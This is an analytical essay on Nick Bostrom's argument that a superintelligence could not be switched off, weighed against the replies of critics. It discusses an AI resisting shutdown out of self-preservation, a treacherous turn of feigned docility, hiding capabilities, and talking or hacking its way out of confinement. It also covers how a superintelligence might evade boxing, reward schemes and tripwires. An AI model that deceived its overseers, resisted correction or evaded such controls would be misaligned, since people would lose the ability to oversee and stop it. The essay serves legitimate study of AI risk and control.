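# Nick Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence could not be stopped, and the replies to it

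## The book and the ideas its argument needs

*Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is about what would happen if people built machines far more intelligent than themselves, and whether anyone could then control them. Oxford University Press published the book in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September. At the time, Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at the University of Oxford that studied threats to humanity's long-term survival. Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended the book, and it introduced a general audience to a subject that researchers had until then discussed mainly in conference papers and edited volumes.

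Bostrom spent most of the book on what would follow a breakthrough in machine intelligence, and did not try to show that one was close. He thought it "somewhat likely" this century but said that nobody could date it with any precision. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal *Futures*, Brundage (2015) divides the book into three parts: the possible routes to superintelligence, the reasons to expect a catastrophe by default, and the strategies that might prevent one. Bostrom was arguing against what he called the "null hypothesis", the view that people can safely ignore the prospect of superintelligence for now. Brundage judged that Bostrom had demolished that view, but also found the book "highly tentative and caveated". Bostrom himself warns in the preface that many of the book's points "are probably wrong".

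Bostrom's argument starts from a comparison with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. He attributes this to a modest human advantage in general intelligence, compounded over many generations. A machine with a much larger advantage might have roughly the same power over people. One natural reply is that people will build the machine, whereas gorillas did not build us, so people can confine it or switch it off if it misbehaves. Bostrom agrees that building the machine is an advantage but doubts that these measures would be enough, and he uses a few terms to explain why.

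### The terms

Bostrom usually defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. He had already pointed out in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify, because it was good only at chess.

In the book he distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together perform far better than any existing group. Bostrom's example is "MegaEarth", a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one scientist of Newton's or Einstein's calibre appears in every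 ten billion people, MegaEarth would have about 700,000 of them alive at once. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, as far above us as we are above chimpanzees.

Bostrom treats the three as equivalent in the long run, because each could develop the technology needed to create the others. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks found this odd, and objected in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019) that AI had improved through better theories and larger capacity, not through faster processors alone. That is a fair point about the history of AI, but it doesn't quite answer Bostrom, who thinks a very fast mind could do the research that leads to a better one, much as a human laboratory might, and in far less time.

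He also thinks machines could become much more capable than us. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while the microprocessors of 2014 ran at around two billion cycles a second. Software can copy itself onto any available hardware, and the copies can share what they learn and work toward the same goal without the quarrels that slow down human organisations.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. Bostrom calls it slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. A laboratory that had a human-level system on Monday and a superintelligence by Wednesday would have gone through a fast takeoff. He expresses the speed as a ratio:

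$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Feedback arises once the machine does much of the work of improving itself, because each gain in its intelligence then adds to the optimization power behind the next gain. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, intelligence $I$ at first doubles every 18 months, following $dI/dt = cI$, where $c$ is a constant effort by outsiders. When the machine's own contribution has grown to equal theirs, the equation becomes $dI/dt = (c+I)I$. The next doubling then takes 7.5 months, and a thousandfold gain from the same point takes just under 18 months.

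Wilks calls this mathematics decorative, and Bostrom himself says the ratio is only qualitative until someone specifies how to measure its parts. The numbers in the illustration follow from its assumptions, especially the assumption that improvement keeps getting easier as the system grows. Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one, but he does not rule out a slow one.

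A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The United States may have had one, or nearly had one, between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top and no effective rival, such as a world government with a monopoly on nuclear weapons or a single AI that ran everything. The United States did not use its advantage to form a singleton. Bostrom thinks a machine might, since some of what restrains human governments need not restrain it. For instance, a single unified agent has no factions, so it would not have to worry, as human conspirators do, that a smaller group within the conspiracy will seize power next.

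An instrumental goal is something an agent seeks because it helps with its other goals. For example, someone who wants to open a restaurant will usually want money first, whatever food they plan to serve. Bostrom pairs this idea with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a machine could be brilliant and care only about making paperclips. He then argues that very different final goals lead to many of the same instrumental goals, including staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming smarter, improving one's technology and acquiring resources.

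Bostrom expects almost any final goal to give a machine a reason to avoid being switched off, because if the goal concerns the future, the machine can usually do more for it by staying on. A machine built to make paperclips, for example, makes no more of them once people switch it off. The argument doesn't assume that the machine fears death or hates people, and it would also apply to a machine with a harmless-sounding goal, such as working out the digits of pi.

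Wilks asks why such a machine should keep its goals fixed when people change theirs. Bostrom argues that an agent judges a proposed change by its current goals, and by that standard the change will usually look like a loss. He allows exceptions, such as an agent that alters its goals to win the trust of others. He also thinks that for a machine that can copy itself, keeping its goal is in a sense more basic than survival. Such a system might not mind being shut down if it expected its programmers to replace it with another pursuing the same goal. So he describes a strong tendency to stay on, but one that depends on what the machine expects to happen after it stops.

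The last two terms name ways to prevent harm from an AI. Capability control limits what the AI is able to do, for example by running it on a computer with no network connection inside a metal mesh that blocks radio signals. Motivation selection shapes its goals, for example by having it aim to answer questions while affecting the rest of the world as little as possible. Bostrom favours combining the two where possible. But he regards capability control, which includes locks and off switches, as a supplement, and writes that people should see physical confinement as "icing on the cake".

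### Earlier warnings

The idea of switching off a thinking machine is almost as old as the computer. On 15 May 1951 the BBC broadcast a lecture by Alan Turing, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951). In a passage that Wilks quotes, Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", and said that even then "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He did not say whether the switch would work. Elsewhere he was more pessimistic. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) quotes his remark that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote that the first "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under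 control.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, argued in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* that confining a superintelligence was inherently impractical. He asked readers to imagine themselves locked in a house, with only limited contact with captors who thought a million times more slowly. Given years of their own time, he wrote, the prisoners would surely think of helpful advice that would incidentally set them free. In 2003 Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence might become "unstoppably powerful", since it would be cleverer than people and could invent new technology, such as weapons able to disarm a nuclear power. In the same paper he described the paperclip maker, which would resist any attempt to change its goal, and suggested that the final step to superintelligence might take days. He concluded that designers must give the machine friendly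 motivations from the start. Much of what he added in 2014 was a detailed account of why the other safeguards might fail.

### Three claims in one argument

Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence could not be stopped runs through chapters 5 to 10 of *Superintelligence*. In chapter 5 he asks whether one project could get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. In chapter 6 he lists the skills that a superintelligence might use against its makers, and sketches a takeover that begins with software alone. Chapter 7 covers the instrumental goals that connect the parts of the argument. Chapter 8 introduces the treacherous turn, his term for when an AI that cooperated while it was weak pursues its own goals once it is strong. He reviews methods of control in chapter 9, and in chapter 10 considers whether a machine that only answers questions would be safer. He put parts of the case more briefly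 in the 2014 article with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and in a 2015 TED talk in which he asked where the internet's off switch was.

The argument makes three separate claims. The first is that containment would fail, because a superintelligence behind physical and informational barriers would find a way through them or talk someone into opening them. The second is that people could not shut down a superintelligence at large, because it would foresee the attempt and have the means to defeat it. The third is that people would not see the danger in time, either because the machine behaved well until it no longer had to or because the takeoff was too fast for them to react.

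The pessimistic conclusion needs all of these claims, and the evidence for each is of a different kind. If containment held, no one would need to hunt down an escaped system. If people could reliably shut down an escaped system, a breach would be a serious accident that they could learn from. If they could see the danger early enough, they might stop before building the system, or switch it off while it was still weak. A critic therefore needs to refute only one claim to break this argument, though a claim refuted in one scenario, such as a slow takeoff, may still hold in another.

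In places Bostrom states his claims without qualification. He writes in the preface that an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences, and that "our fate would be sealed". In chapter 8 he writes that if an AI already has a decisive strategic advantage, any attempt to stop it will fail. This second claim is close to true by definition, since an agent that others could stop would not have such an advantage. The substantive dispute is over whether an AI would ever get one.

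Bostrom is usually more careful about particular safeguards. Unplugging a machine from the internet "does not ensure safety" if it can still talk to people. Whether automatic shutdown mechanisms could restrain a full superintelligence must remain "very much in doubt". Muehlhauser and Bostrom write that confinement in general would set human intelligence against superhuman intelligence, and that "we shouldn't be confident the former would prevail". The claim that nobody should be confident of control is weaker than the claim that control is impossible. A single barrier that would certainly hold is enough to refute the claim of impossibility, but refuting the weaker claim requires good grounds for trusting a barrier against an opponent that nobody has yet faced.

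The weaker claim is enough for Bostrom's practical purposes. The failure he has in mind would leave no opportunity to try again, so a one-in-ten chance that the barrier gives way, which people might accept in many other settings, would be far too high. Muehlhauser and Bostrom also argue that confining one group's superintelligence would not solve the problem, because other groups are probably not far behind and some of them may be less careful. They still recommend confinement as an extra precaution while a safe system is under development.

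## Why Bostrom thinks a superintelligence at large could not be switched off

Nobody could switch off an AI that already dominated the world, more or less by definition. It is harder to show how a program in a laboratory could reach that position while its makers still own the building, the computers and the power supply. Bostrom tries to show this in chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*. He leaves aside for the moment why a machine might seek power, and asks whether one that sought it could gain it.

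### Six superpowers

Bostrom first warns against picturing a superintelligence as good with numbers but bad with people. An early system might be like that, because improving itself would mostly take the skills of a programmer or an engineer. But once it was good enough at improving itself, it could build the skills it lacked, including empathy and political judgement. He also doubts that familiar measures of intelligence would help much. If we learned that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would still have no idea what it could do, and it might be good at little except intelligence tests. So Bostrom lists six tasks that would matter in a struggle for power, and says that a system that "sufficiently excels" at one of them has a superpower.

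| Superpower | Skills | What an AI could use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming, research on better ways of thinking | Making itself smarter |
| Strategising | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Reaching distant goals, overcoming intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Understanding and persuading people | Recruiting helpers, talking its way out of confinement, swaying governments and organisations |
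| Hacking | Finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems | Breaking out of confinement, taking over computers, stealing money, hijacking infrastructure and military robots |
| Technology research | Designing advanced technologies | Creating military forces and surveillance systems, colonising space |
| Economic productivity | Intellectual work that people will pay for | Earning money to buy hardware, services and influence |

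Whether a skill counts as a superpower depends on how good everyone else is. Bostrom compares the AI's strategising, social manipulation and hacking with the abilities of whoever it is up against, such as rival strategists, the people it wants to influence, or computer security experts. He sets a higher bar for the other three superpowers, requiring the AI to substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of the world. An AI that earned its owners several billion dollars a year would not have the economic superpower, because the rest of the world economy would still be about ten thousand times larger. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of the chapter for an online reading group, applies the higher bar to all six. That is simpler, but it makes the hacking superpower sound too rare, since an AI could break into one company's computers without outperforming all security experts combined.

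By definition, an AI with the hacking superpower is much better at breaking into computers than the experts are at keeping it out, so anyone who grants the superpower has already granted a good deal of what Bostrom wants to prove. He grants it because he thinks the difference in intelligence between a superintelligence and an ordinary person might be closer to that between an ordinary person and a beetle than to that between a scientific genius and an ordinary person.

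He also argues that an AI with one superpower could often get the others. Intelligence amplification is the most direct way, because a system that can redesign its own mind can give itself new skills. A brilliant strategist could take a longer route, such as arranging for human researchers to concentrate on improving it. But a huge population of human-like digital minds might produce more than the rest of the world economy and still be poor at strategy, and an AI built for engineering might design revolutionary machines but lack every other skill. Bostrom suspects, though, that an engineer that good would need a wide range of abilities, because it would also have to understand what its users meant, deal with unexpected faults and get hold of materials. He leaves open whether a narrower one is possible. This matters for the off switch because an AI that was excellent at engineering but very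 bad at understanding people might not foresee that anyone would try to switch it off.

### From the laboratory to a takeover

Bostrom then imagines how a superintelligence without any equals might use these skills to take control of the world, in four phases.

In the pre-criticality phase, researchers build what Bostrom calls a seed AI, a system that can improve its own intelligence. At first, human programmers do most of the work of improving it. They could presumably switch it off as easily as any other program.

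The recursive self-improvement phase starts when the AI becomes better at designing AI than its programmers are. Each improvement helps it find the next, so its abilities rise very fast. It gains the intelligence amplification superpower and uses that to develop the other five. By the end of this phase it is superintelligent, though it may still be running on an isolated computer in the laboratory.

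In the third phase, covert preparation, the AI works out a long-term plan and hides what it is doing. It might conceal how capable it has become and pretend to be docile. If its makers have cut it off from the internet, it persuades them to connect it or hacks its way out. It can then spread to other computers, which gives it more processing power and information, and raise money legally or illegally. It also needs a way to act in the physical world, so it might take over robots and automated laboratories, recruit people to help it, or pay for what it wants.

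Overt implementation begins once the AI is strong enough to no longer need secrecy. It might start by attacking people and any automated systems that could oppose it. If it were sure people could not interfere, it might ignore them and build on such a scale that it destroyed their environment. Bostrom also mentions methods that would not require new weapons, such as manipulating politics and financial markets, but thinks they might be unnecessarily slow.

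Bostrom expects resistance in this last phase to come too late because the AI chooses when the phase begins. It acts openly only once it expects to win, so by the time everyone can see the danger, it already has what it needs to survive their response. People would have had to switch it off earlier, either while it still depended on its makers' computers or while it was secretly preparing. He doesn't say how long the secret preparation would last. The longer it took, the more chances people would have to notice an unexplained payment or a data centre using more electricity than it should.

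Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would need very little at the start. He writes that its power "resides in its brain, not its hands", and that one compliant person would probably be enough to help it complete its covert preparation. An ordinary computer screen might be enough to reach that person. But he says this about the screen when discussing systems that face no intelligent opposition, and people hunting for an escaped AI would be such opposition, even if they were much less intelligent than the AI. Secrecy prevents a hunt, because nobody looks for a system they believe is still harmless in its laboratory. If someone did notice, the AI would have to finish preparing while people tried to stop it, and one helper and a screen might no longer be enough.

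Two readers argued over a similar point in the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*. One imagined an AI that only traded shares but ended up with trillions of dollars. The other replied that the world would permanently close the stock markets before it let a single trader become that dominant. That is a plausible limit on how much an AI could take before anyone objected, but it is a weaker objection to Bostrom's scenario. A few million dollars would attract far less attention and might be enough for a system that only needed to rent computers and pay some helpers.

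Bostrom presents the details of such scenarios as illustrations, because nobody can know what a superintelligence would do. He concludes that it would "likely" rearrange the Earth's resources to suit its goals, provided that it had no intellectual peers and that people had not arranged effective safety measures in advance. He adds that a scenario thought up by humans sets only a lower bound on what the AI could achieve, because the AI would probably find a better plan. That is true only if the human plan would itself have worked. In an endnote, Bostrom accepts that the AI might fail, since it could be rational for it to take a gamble with poor odds if it had no better option. For instance, an AI that expected its makers to replace it next week might try to escape before it was ready, and they might catch it.

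### "Couldn't we just pull the plug?"

Bostrom has answered this question directly at least twice. In Oxford University Press's interview *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014), the interviewer asked whether people couldn't just pull the plug or remove the batteries. Bostrom replied that even systems with no will of their own and no ability to plan can be hard to switch off, and asked where the off switch to the entire internet was. He said a superintelligence that was free to roam could presumably foresee that people might try to switch it off and, if it did not want that, take precautions. He added that films mislead people about this because human writers invent the machine's plan and need it to have a flaw that the heroes can find, whereas a real superintelligence's plans "would very likely work".

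He gave a similar answer the next year in his TED talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (2015). He said that switching the system off is "not necessarily so easy" if we have grown dependent on it, and again used the internet as his example. He then asked why the chimpanzees or the Neanderthals had never flicked the off switch to humanity, when they "certainly had reasons". He said that people do have an off switch, and made a choking noise to show what he meant. He argued that we are an intelligent adversary that can anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would be much better at this.

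One obvious objection to the comparison is that chimpanzees did not design us and had no chance to build in a switch. Bostrom anticipated this when he invited Oxford University Press's readers to imagine that each of us had a small switch on the neck, and asked whether that would really help the other great apes much. It probably wouldn't, because there are billions of us living all over the world. Relative to its weight, a chimpanzee is about twice as strong as a fit man, as Bostrom says in the TED talk, and one that got close enough could certainly kill a person, but it could not kill all of us. So the comparison applies better to an AI with copies in many places than to a single machine in a locked room.

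A second difficulty with the comparison is that chimpanzees never plotted against us, so humans did not come to dominate them by foreseeing a plot and guarding against it. Chimpanzees do not know that their fate depends on us, whereas people have been discussing the danger from thinking machines since Turing's time. The comparison supports the general claim that a much less intelligent species has little control over what happens to it, but gives less support to the specific claim that a superintelligence would foresee and block our attempt to switch it off. Neanderthals are a better case in one respect, since their abilities were far closer to ours, but researchers still disagree about why they died out and how much modern humans contributed.

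That leaves the reasoning about planning, which doesn't depend on apes. It seems hard to dispute that an AI that can predict what people will do, and has a reason to stay on, will think of the off switch at least as readily as we do. But Bostrom's confidence that it could do anything about the switch varies. He told Oxford University Press that the AI's plans would very likely work, but in the TED talk he concluded only that "we should not be confident that we have this under control". He was more hopeful about control that people arrange in advance. When Miles, in *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says* (2014), asked whether it was impossible to control a superintelligence because we are merely intelligent, Bostrom answered that it was "not impossible" but "extremely difficult". He added that once someone had developed an unsafe one, we could not put it back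 in the bottle.

### Too costly to switch off, or able to prevent it

Bostrom suggests that people might fail to switch off a dangerous AI either because doing so would cause them too much harm or because the AI would stop them.

If hospitals, banks and power companies all relied on one AI system and it began to behave strangely, its operators could still cut the power. But they might hesitate for days, because patients would die, payments would stop, and nobody would be sure that the behaviour was dangerous. Even an ordinary program with no goals could put them in this position, without doing anything to protect itself. If the operators became convinced that the alternative was human extinction, they would presumably accept almost any harm from a shutdown. So dependence is a reason to expect people to act late, or to disagree about whether to act, but it doesn't by itself show that they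 could not switch the system off. They could also prepare for a shutdown, for example by keeping older systems working and practising without the AI.

To actively prevent its own shutdown, an AI needs a reason to stay on, enough foresight to predict the attempt, and the means to defeat it. If it has all three, it makes no difference how much people are willing to sacrifice. Backup systems help only if the AI cannot reach them.

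How much each reason matters depends on the speed of the takeoff. In the four-phase scenario, an AI might become superintelligent within days, before almost anyone had come to depend on it, but people would already depend on the computers it had spread to. If copies were running in data centres that also handled payments and medical records, people would have to find every copy or shut down the data centres to stop the AI. In a slow takeoff, dependence on the AI itself could build up over years, in full view. An AI could also use dependence to prevent a shutdown, by making itself so useful that people were reluctant to switch it off.

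The internet is an awkward example because it is hard to switch off for reasons other than intelligence. People could not easily do without it, and many separate organisations run its parts, so there would be no single switch even if everyone agreed to turn it off. But the internet does not resist being switched off, and Bostrom's argument depends mostly on what an intelligent system would add to these obstacles.

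### The argument step by step

Other writers have set out the larger argument, that a superintelligence could destroy humanity, in a few premises. Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), gives three: the first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, the orthogonality thesis is true, and the machine's instrumental goals would probably be bad for people. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from a university seminar, replaces the claim about strategic advantage with a stronger one, that the AI has the "cognitive and physical means" to control any resources on Earth. The philosopher John Hawthorne and his co-authors, in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, analyse a version with only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. None of these versions spells out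 why people would fail to switch the system off along the way. That part of Bostrom's case can be put as follows:

1. A superintelligence has goals that it can serve better by staying on.
2. It gets onto computers that its makers do not control.
3. It finishes preparing before anyone switches it off.
4. Once a superintelligence has escaped and finished preparing, it can defeat any attempt to switch it off.
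5. An agent that can serve its goals better by staying on, and can defeat any attempt to switch it off, will do so.
6. Therefore, no attempt to switch it off will succeed.

The argument is valid: if the premises are true, the conclusion must be too. Premise 3 rules out switching the AI off before it is ready. Premises 2, 3 and 4 imply that it can defeat any later attempt, and premises 1 and 5 imply that it will. The argument needs premise 5 because, as Bostrom notes, an AI might have great powers and choose not to use them.

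*Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a summary of one objection, suggests that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses, which could make it fail. The claim that a superintelligence would be out of control relies on general intelligence, while the claim that it could have any goal relies only on skill at finding means to an end. If a generally intelligent machine would also think about whether its goals were worth having, it might not keep a goal like making paperclips, and premise 1 could fail for the same machine that makes premise 4 plausible. Bostrom has a fairly good reply. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends, and most of the skills behind the superpowers, such as hacking and strategy, seem to be of this kind. An AI could use them to fight off a shutdown without considering whether its goal was good. Still, the objection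 shows that a machine's intelligence is not enough on its own to support premise 1.

Premise 1 is also less secure than it looks because an AI might settle for being nearly certain of success. Miles asked Bostrom about an AI whose only task was to make 100 paperclips a day for ten days. Bostrom replied that it would still want to remove people, since they might switch it off before it finished, and that afterwards it could keep recounting the paperclips, perhaps with a counting machine the size of a planet, to be slightly surer of the total. This is right for an AI that always tries to raise its chance of success, however small the gain. But an AI that stopped once it was 99% sure would have much less reason to resist being switched off. Bostrom rightly observes that artificial agents need not settle for good enough, as humans often do, but this doesn't show that they won't.

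Premise 2 doesn't require the AI to outwit anyone. *Bostrom should modify his standard reply*, a comment on the TED talk, points out that terrorists could release a dangerous AI on purpose even if its original developers knew how to contain such systems. Someone might also give the AI internet access to make it more useful.

The argument relies mostly on premise 4, though how much depends on what "finished preparing" means. If it means that the AI has become too strong for anyone to stop, premise 4 is true by definition, and the argument depends on whether an AI would get that far before someone stopped it, which is premise 3. If it means something people could check, such as having copies on ten thousand computers, a few million dollars and a dozen paid helpers, premise 3 is much easier to believe. But premise 4 is then much harder to believe, because the police have broken up criminal gangs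 that had all of these things.

Bostrom would answer that a gang is not superintelligent and that an AI could do far more with the same resources. In his scenario, the AI would most likely do so by inventing technology that nobody else could counter. He admits in an endnote that it might need laboratory equipment, to the extent that clever design cannot replace experiments. The argument therefore depends on the claim that an AI could use its intelligence to turn a small, secret foothold into overwhelming strength before people noticed and reacted. It also assumes that people would have no other AI of similar ability to help them.

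Some rough numbers show how much depends on that claim. Someone who accepted premise 5 and gave each of the first four premises a 60% chance of being true, given the ones before it, would put the chance that all were true at about 13%. That would be enough to justify Bostrom's concern about relying on an off switch. Lowering the figure for premise 4 alone to 2% would reduce the overall chance to about 0.4%.

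## Why Bostrom thinks containment and testing would fail

A careful laboratory would try to keep its superintelligence from reaching anyone else's computers. It could confine the machine and test it for a long time before giving it any freedom. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains why he doesn't trust confinement (chapter 9) or testing (chapter 8).

Bostrom starts from the principal-agent problem in economics. Danaher, in a summary of chapter 9 for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, gives the example of someone who pays an agent to find them a house. The buyer cannot easily check how many houses the agent looked at, and the agent mostly wants the fee. An AI project has this problem twice. Its sponsors need the engineers to do the job properly, which is difficult but familiar. The engineers then need the AI to do what they want, which Bostrom calls the control problem.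 A buyer can learn whom to trust by watching how an agent behaves over several purchases, but Bostrom thinks this won't work with an AI that may become far cleverer than the people watching it. He also thinks methods of control must be in place before the AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it might be strong enough to resist them.

### Four ways to limit an AI

Bostrom discusses four kinds of capability control: boxing, incentive methods, stunting and tripwires.

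Boxing restricts the ways in which an AI can affect the world or learn about it. Physical boxing takes away anything the AI could act with, such as a robot arm or a network connection, except for a few approved outputs. Bostrom has few objections to this in principle, but he worries about channels that nobody has thought of. A computer's circuits give off weak radio waves, for example, so an AI without a transmitter might still send a signal. Danaher asks how many readers had thought of radio before Bostrom pointed it out. People can block such a channel only if they know about it, and a box that looks secure may make them careless.

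The radio example shows that a laboratory could believe it had blocked every channel out and be wrong, which is enough to support Bostrom's claim that nobody should be confident in containment. An unexpected channel is not enough for an escape, though, because a signal is useful to the AI only if something outside receives it and acts on it.

Informational boxing limits what passes between the AI and people. The AI might communicate only through typed messages or, in the most extreme version, only by answering yes or no. Bostrom's main objection is that somebody has to read the answers, and a clever enough AI might trick or persuade this gatekeeper into letting it out. Experiments in which one person plays the AI and another plays the gatekeeper give some idea of how this might happen, but his objection rests mostly on the general point that people can be manipulated.

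An AI that could answer only yes or no would have a much harder time manipulating someone. But its answers would have to carry information to be useful, and false information can do harm. Suppose researchers ask whether a new drug is safe, and the AI says yes when it knows the drug will kill people. The AI has then affected the outside world without leaving its box. The researchers have some protection, because they choose the questions and can test the drug themselves. But the more of the AI's answers they have to check, the less work it saves them.

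*Superintelligence 13*, a summary of the same chapter for an online reading group, notes that boxing is difficult in general because an AI must interact with the world to be useful. A completely sealed computer would be safe but useless, and some sponsors would not pay for it. Bostrom thinks perfect isolation is virtually impossible anyway, since any contact with a person breaks it. He argues that every useful box has openings, and that we don't know how small an opening a superintelligence would need. Some computer scientists have gone further and tried to prove that containment cannot work.

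Incentive methods leave the AI free to do harm but try to make cooperation its best option. Human societies already rely on this. We don't need to know that our neighbours share our values if we know they would go to prison for robbing us. According to *Superintelligence 13*, the economist Robin Hanson thinks bringing AIs into our institutions matters more than giving them the right values. But prison deters only people the police can catch. An AI with a decisive strategic advantage would have nobody to fear, so Bostrom also considers an incentive that wouldn't require other agents of similar strength.

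### The reward tokens

In this scheme, the AI's final goal is to receive tokens, which are long secret numbers. People create the numbers before they switch the AI on and store them somewhere safe. They hand over one at a time while the AI behaves well, and destroy the rest if it tries to take them. The numbers are hard to guess, so the AI cannot easily make its own.

The AI might still decide to take over the world to secure its supply of tokens. For instance, an AI that valued each of a thousand tokens equally might expect to receive only 500 by cooperating, because its makers could run out of money or replace it. If it thought a takeover had a 90% chance of getting it all 1,000 tokens and a 10% chance of getting it none, it would expect 900 tokens from a takeover, so it would attempt one.

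Bostrom therefore makes the AI extremely impatient. The first token gives it 99% of all the utility it could ever have, where utility measures how well it has achieved its goal. Each later token gives it 99% of the utility that remains, so the next token is always worth 99 times as much as all the later ones combined.

Suppose the AI believes that defecting, meaning anything other than doing its best for its makers, carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token, and that cooperating carries a risk below 1%. Let the remaining utility be 1. Even if defecting guaranteed the AI every later token, its expected utility would be at most

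$$0.98 \times 0.99 + 0.01 = 0.9802$$

If it cooperates and expects to receive a share $s$ of the later value, its expected utility is more than

$$0.99 \times 0.99 + 0.01s = 0.9801 + 0.01s$$

Cooperating is therefore better as long as $s$ is above 1%, meaning the AI expects to receive more than a hundredth of the later tokens' value. Bostrom leaves out this condition when he says that the AI would always cooperate, but it's easy to meet. The same calculation applies after each token. A takeover is no longer attractive because it could add at most the last 1%.

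Bostrom thinks this might not work, for three reasons that Danaher summarises. The first is that people hand out the tokens, and the AI might not trust them to keep doing so. They could fall ill, make mistakes, or lose control of the project to someone else. The AI might then take precautions that endangered everybody. If it thought there was a 3% chance that its makers would fail to deliver the next token, and only a 2% chance that it would fail to seize the token, it would do better to defect, by the same arithmetic.

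The second reason is that people may not be able to tell whether the AI has earned its token. If it designs an economic policy that looks excellent but ruins the country 20 years later, they will have given it the token long before they find out. The third concerns what Danaher calls "esoteric considerations", such as whether the AI thinks it is living in a computer simulation. Elsewhere in the chapter, Bostrom discusses how this belief might make an AI safer, since it might behave well to please whoever was running the simulation. He calls this "anthropic capture". But an AI with such beliefs might also have unusual ideas about who controls its rewards, so its makers could no longer rely on the 1% and 2% in the calculation.

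The tokens seem to create a further problem, similar to the one about recounting paperclips. They lose value so quickly that the fifth is worth only about a hundred-millionth of the total. By then, an AI with a one-in-a-million doubt about whether its first token was genuine would gain more from checking that token than from earning the next. It might stop working for its makers and spend all its effort on checking.

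The scheme also depends on how strong the AI is. The 2% is the AI's own estimate of the chance that it will lose the next token if it defects. A weak system might put this chance at 50%, and the incentive would work very well. A superintelligence that was nearly certain it could take the whole store before anyone reacted might put it at 0.1%. So the tokens give an AI a good reason to cooperate while people can still punish it, but people would still need to guard the store.

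### Stunting and tripwires

Stunting means limiting an AI's abilities, for example by running it on slow hardware, giving it little memory, or restricting the data it can learn from. Bostrom argues that an AI stunted too much becomes just another piece of unintelligent software, while one stunted too little may be clever enough to overcome its handicaps, perhaps by improving itself. There might be a safe and useful level in between, but people would have to find it without going too far, and it might change whenever someone improved the AI's design.

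One way to avoid the dilemma might be to keep the AI ignorant of dangerous subjects. Bostrom considers an AI that knows only about peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. He doubts that its data would be as narrow as it looked, because a very intelligent system might infer a good deal about the people who collected the data, or work out facts about other subjects by reasoning alone. It's hard to say how far this could go. An AI can learn a lot of mathematics by reasoning, but presumably cannot find out a guard's name unless something in the data bears on it.

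Two readers discussed a version of this idea in the comments on *Superintelligence 13*. One suggested hiding all computer code from the AI, so that if it escaped, it would need weeks to learn how to break into anything. The other doubted that this was possible, because understanding structure is probably part of general intelligence, and the AI might build a more capable mind in its own memory without seeing its program. Even if the first reader was right, the delay would help only if people noticed the escape.

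Tripwires are tests that shut the project down if the AI fails them. Bostrom describes three types. A behavioural tripwire detects an attempt to get out, such as an unexpected radio signal. An ability tripwire goes off if the AI becomes too capable or improves too quickly. A content tripwire monitors what happens inside the AI, such as changes in how it represents its goals. People could also set up "honey pots", tempting opportunities to misbehave, to see whether the AI takes them.

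Bostrom thinks tripwires could be useful, especially during development and in combination with other methods. But an advanced AI might find a way around them that nobody had foreseen. Developers may also lose patience if a tripwire keeps stopping their project after each small change they make, and decide that the tripwire is too sensitive. Or they may keep changing the AI until it no longer sets the tripwire off, which could mean that it has become safe or that it has become better at avoiding detection.

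### The treacherous turn

An AI that wanted to escape would have good reason not to set off any alarms. Bostrom calls it a treacherous turn when an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to do as it likes. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, contains the story he uses to introduce the idea.

In Bostrom's story, AI gradually comes to drive trucks, run trains and guide weapons. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic, and a military drone fires at civilians. Investigators find that the machines made errors of judgement, so engineers build more intelligent ones, and such accidents become rarer. After years of data, people conclude that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is. A group of researchers then develops a much more general AI. They test it in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no harm, and its behaviour becomes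 more reassuring as it becomes more intelligent. By this time the pessimists have been wrong for years, and large industries and many scientific careers depend on the technology. The researchers let the AI out, and it destroys them and everyone else.

The people in the story read the data correctly. Greater intelligence did make trucks safer, because the trucks had crashed through incompetence. The mistake was to assume that the same pattern would hold for a machine that was dangerous because it was competent. As Bostrom puts it, "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". We can learn about the risk of bad driving from a record of a thousand safe trucks, but very little about what a machine would do if nobody could stop it.

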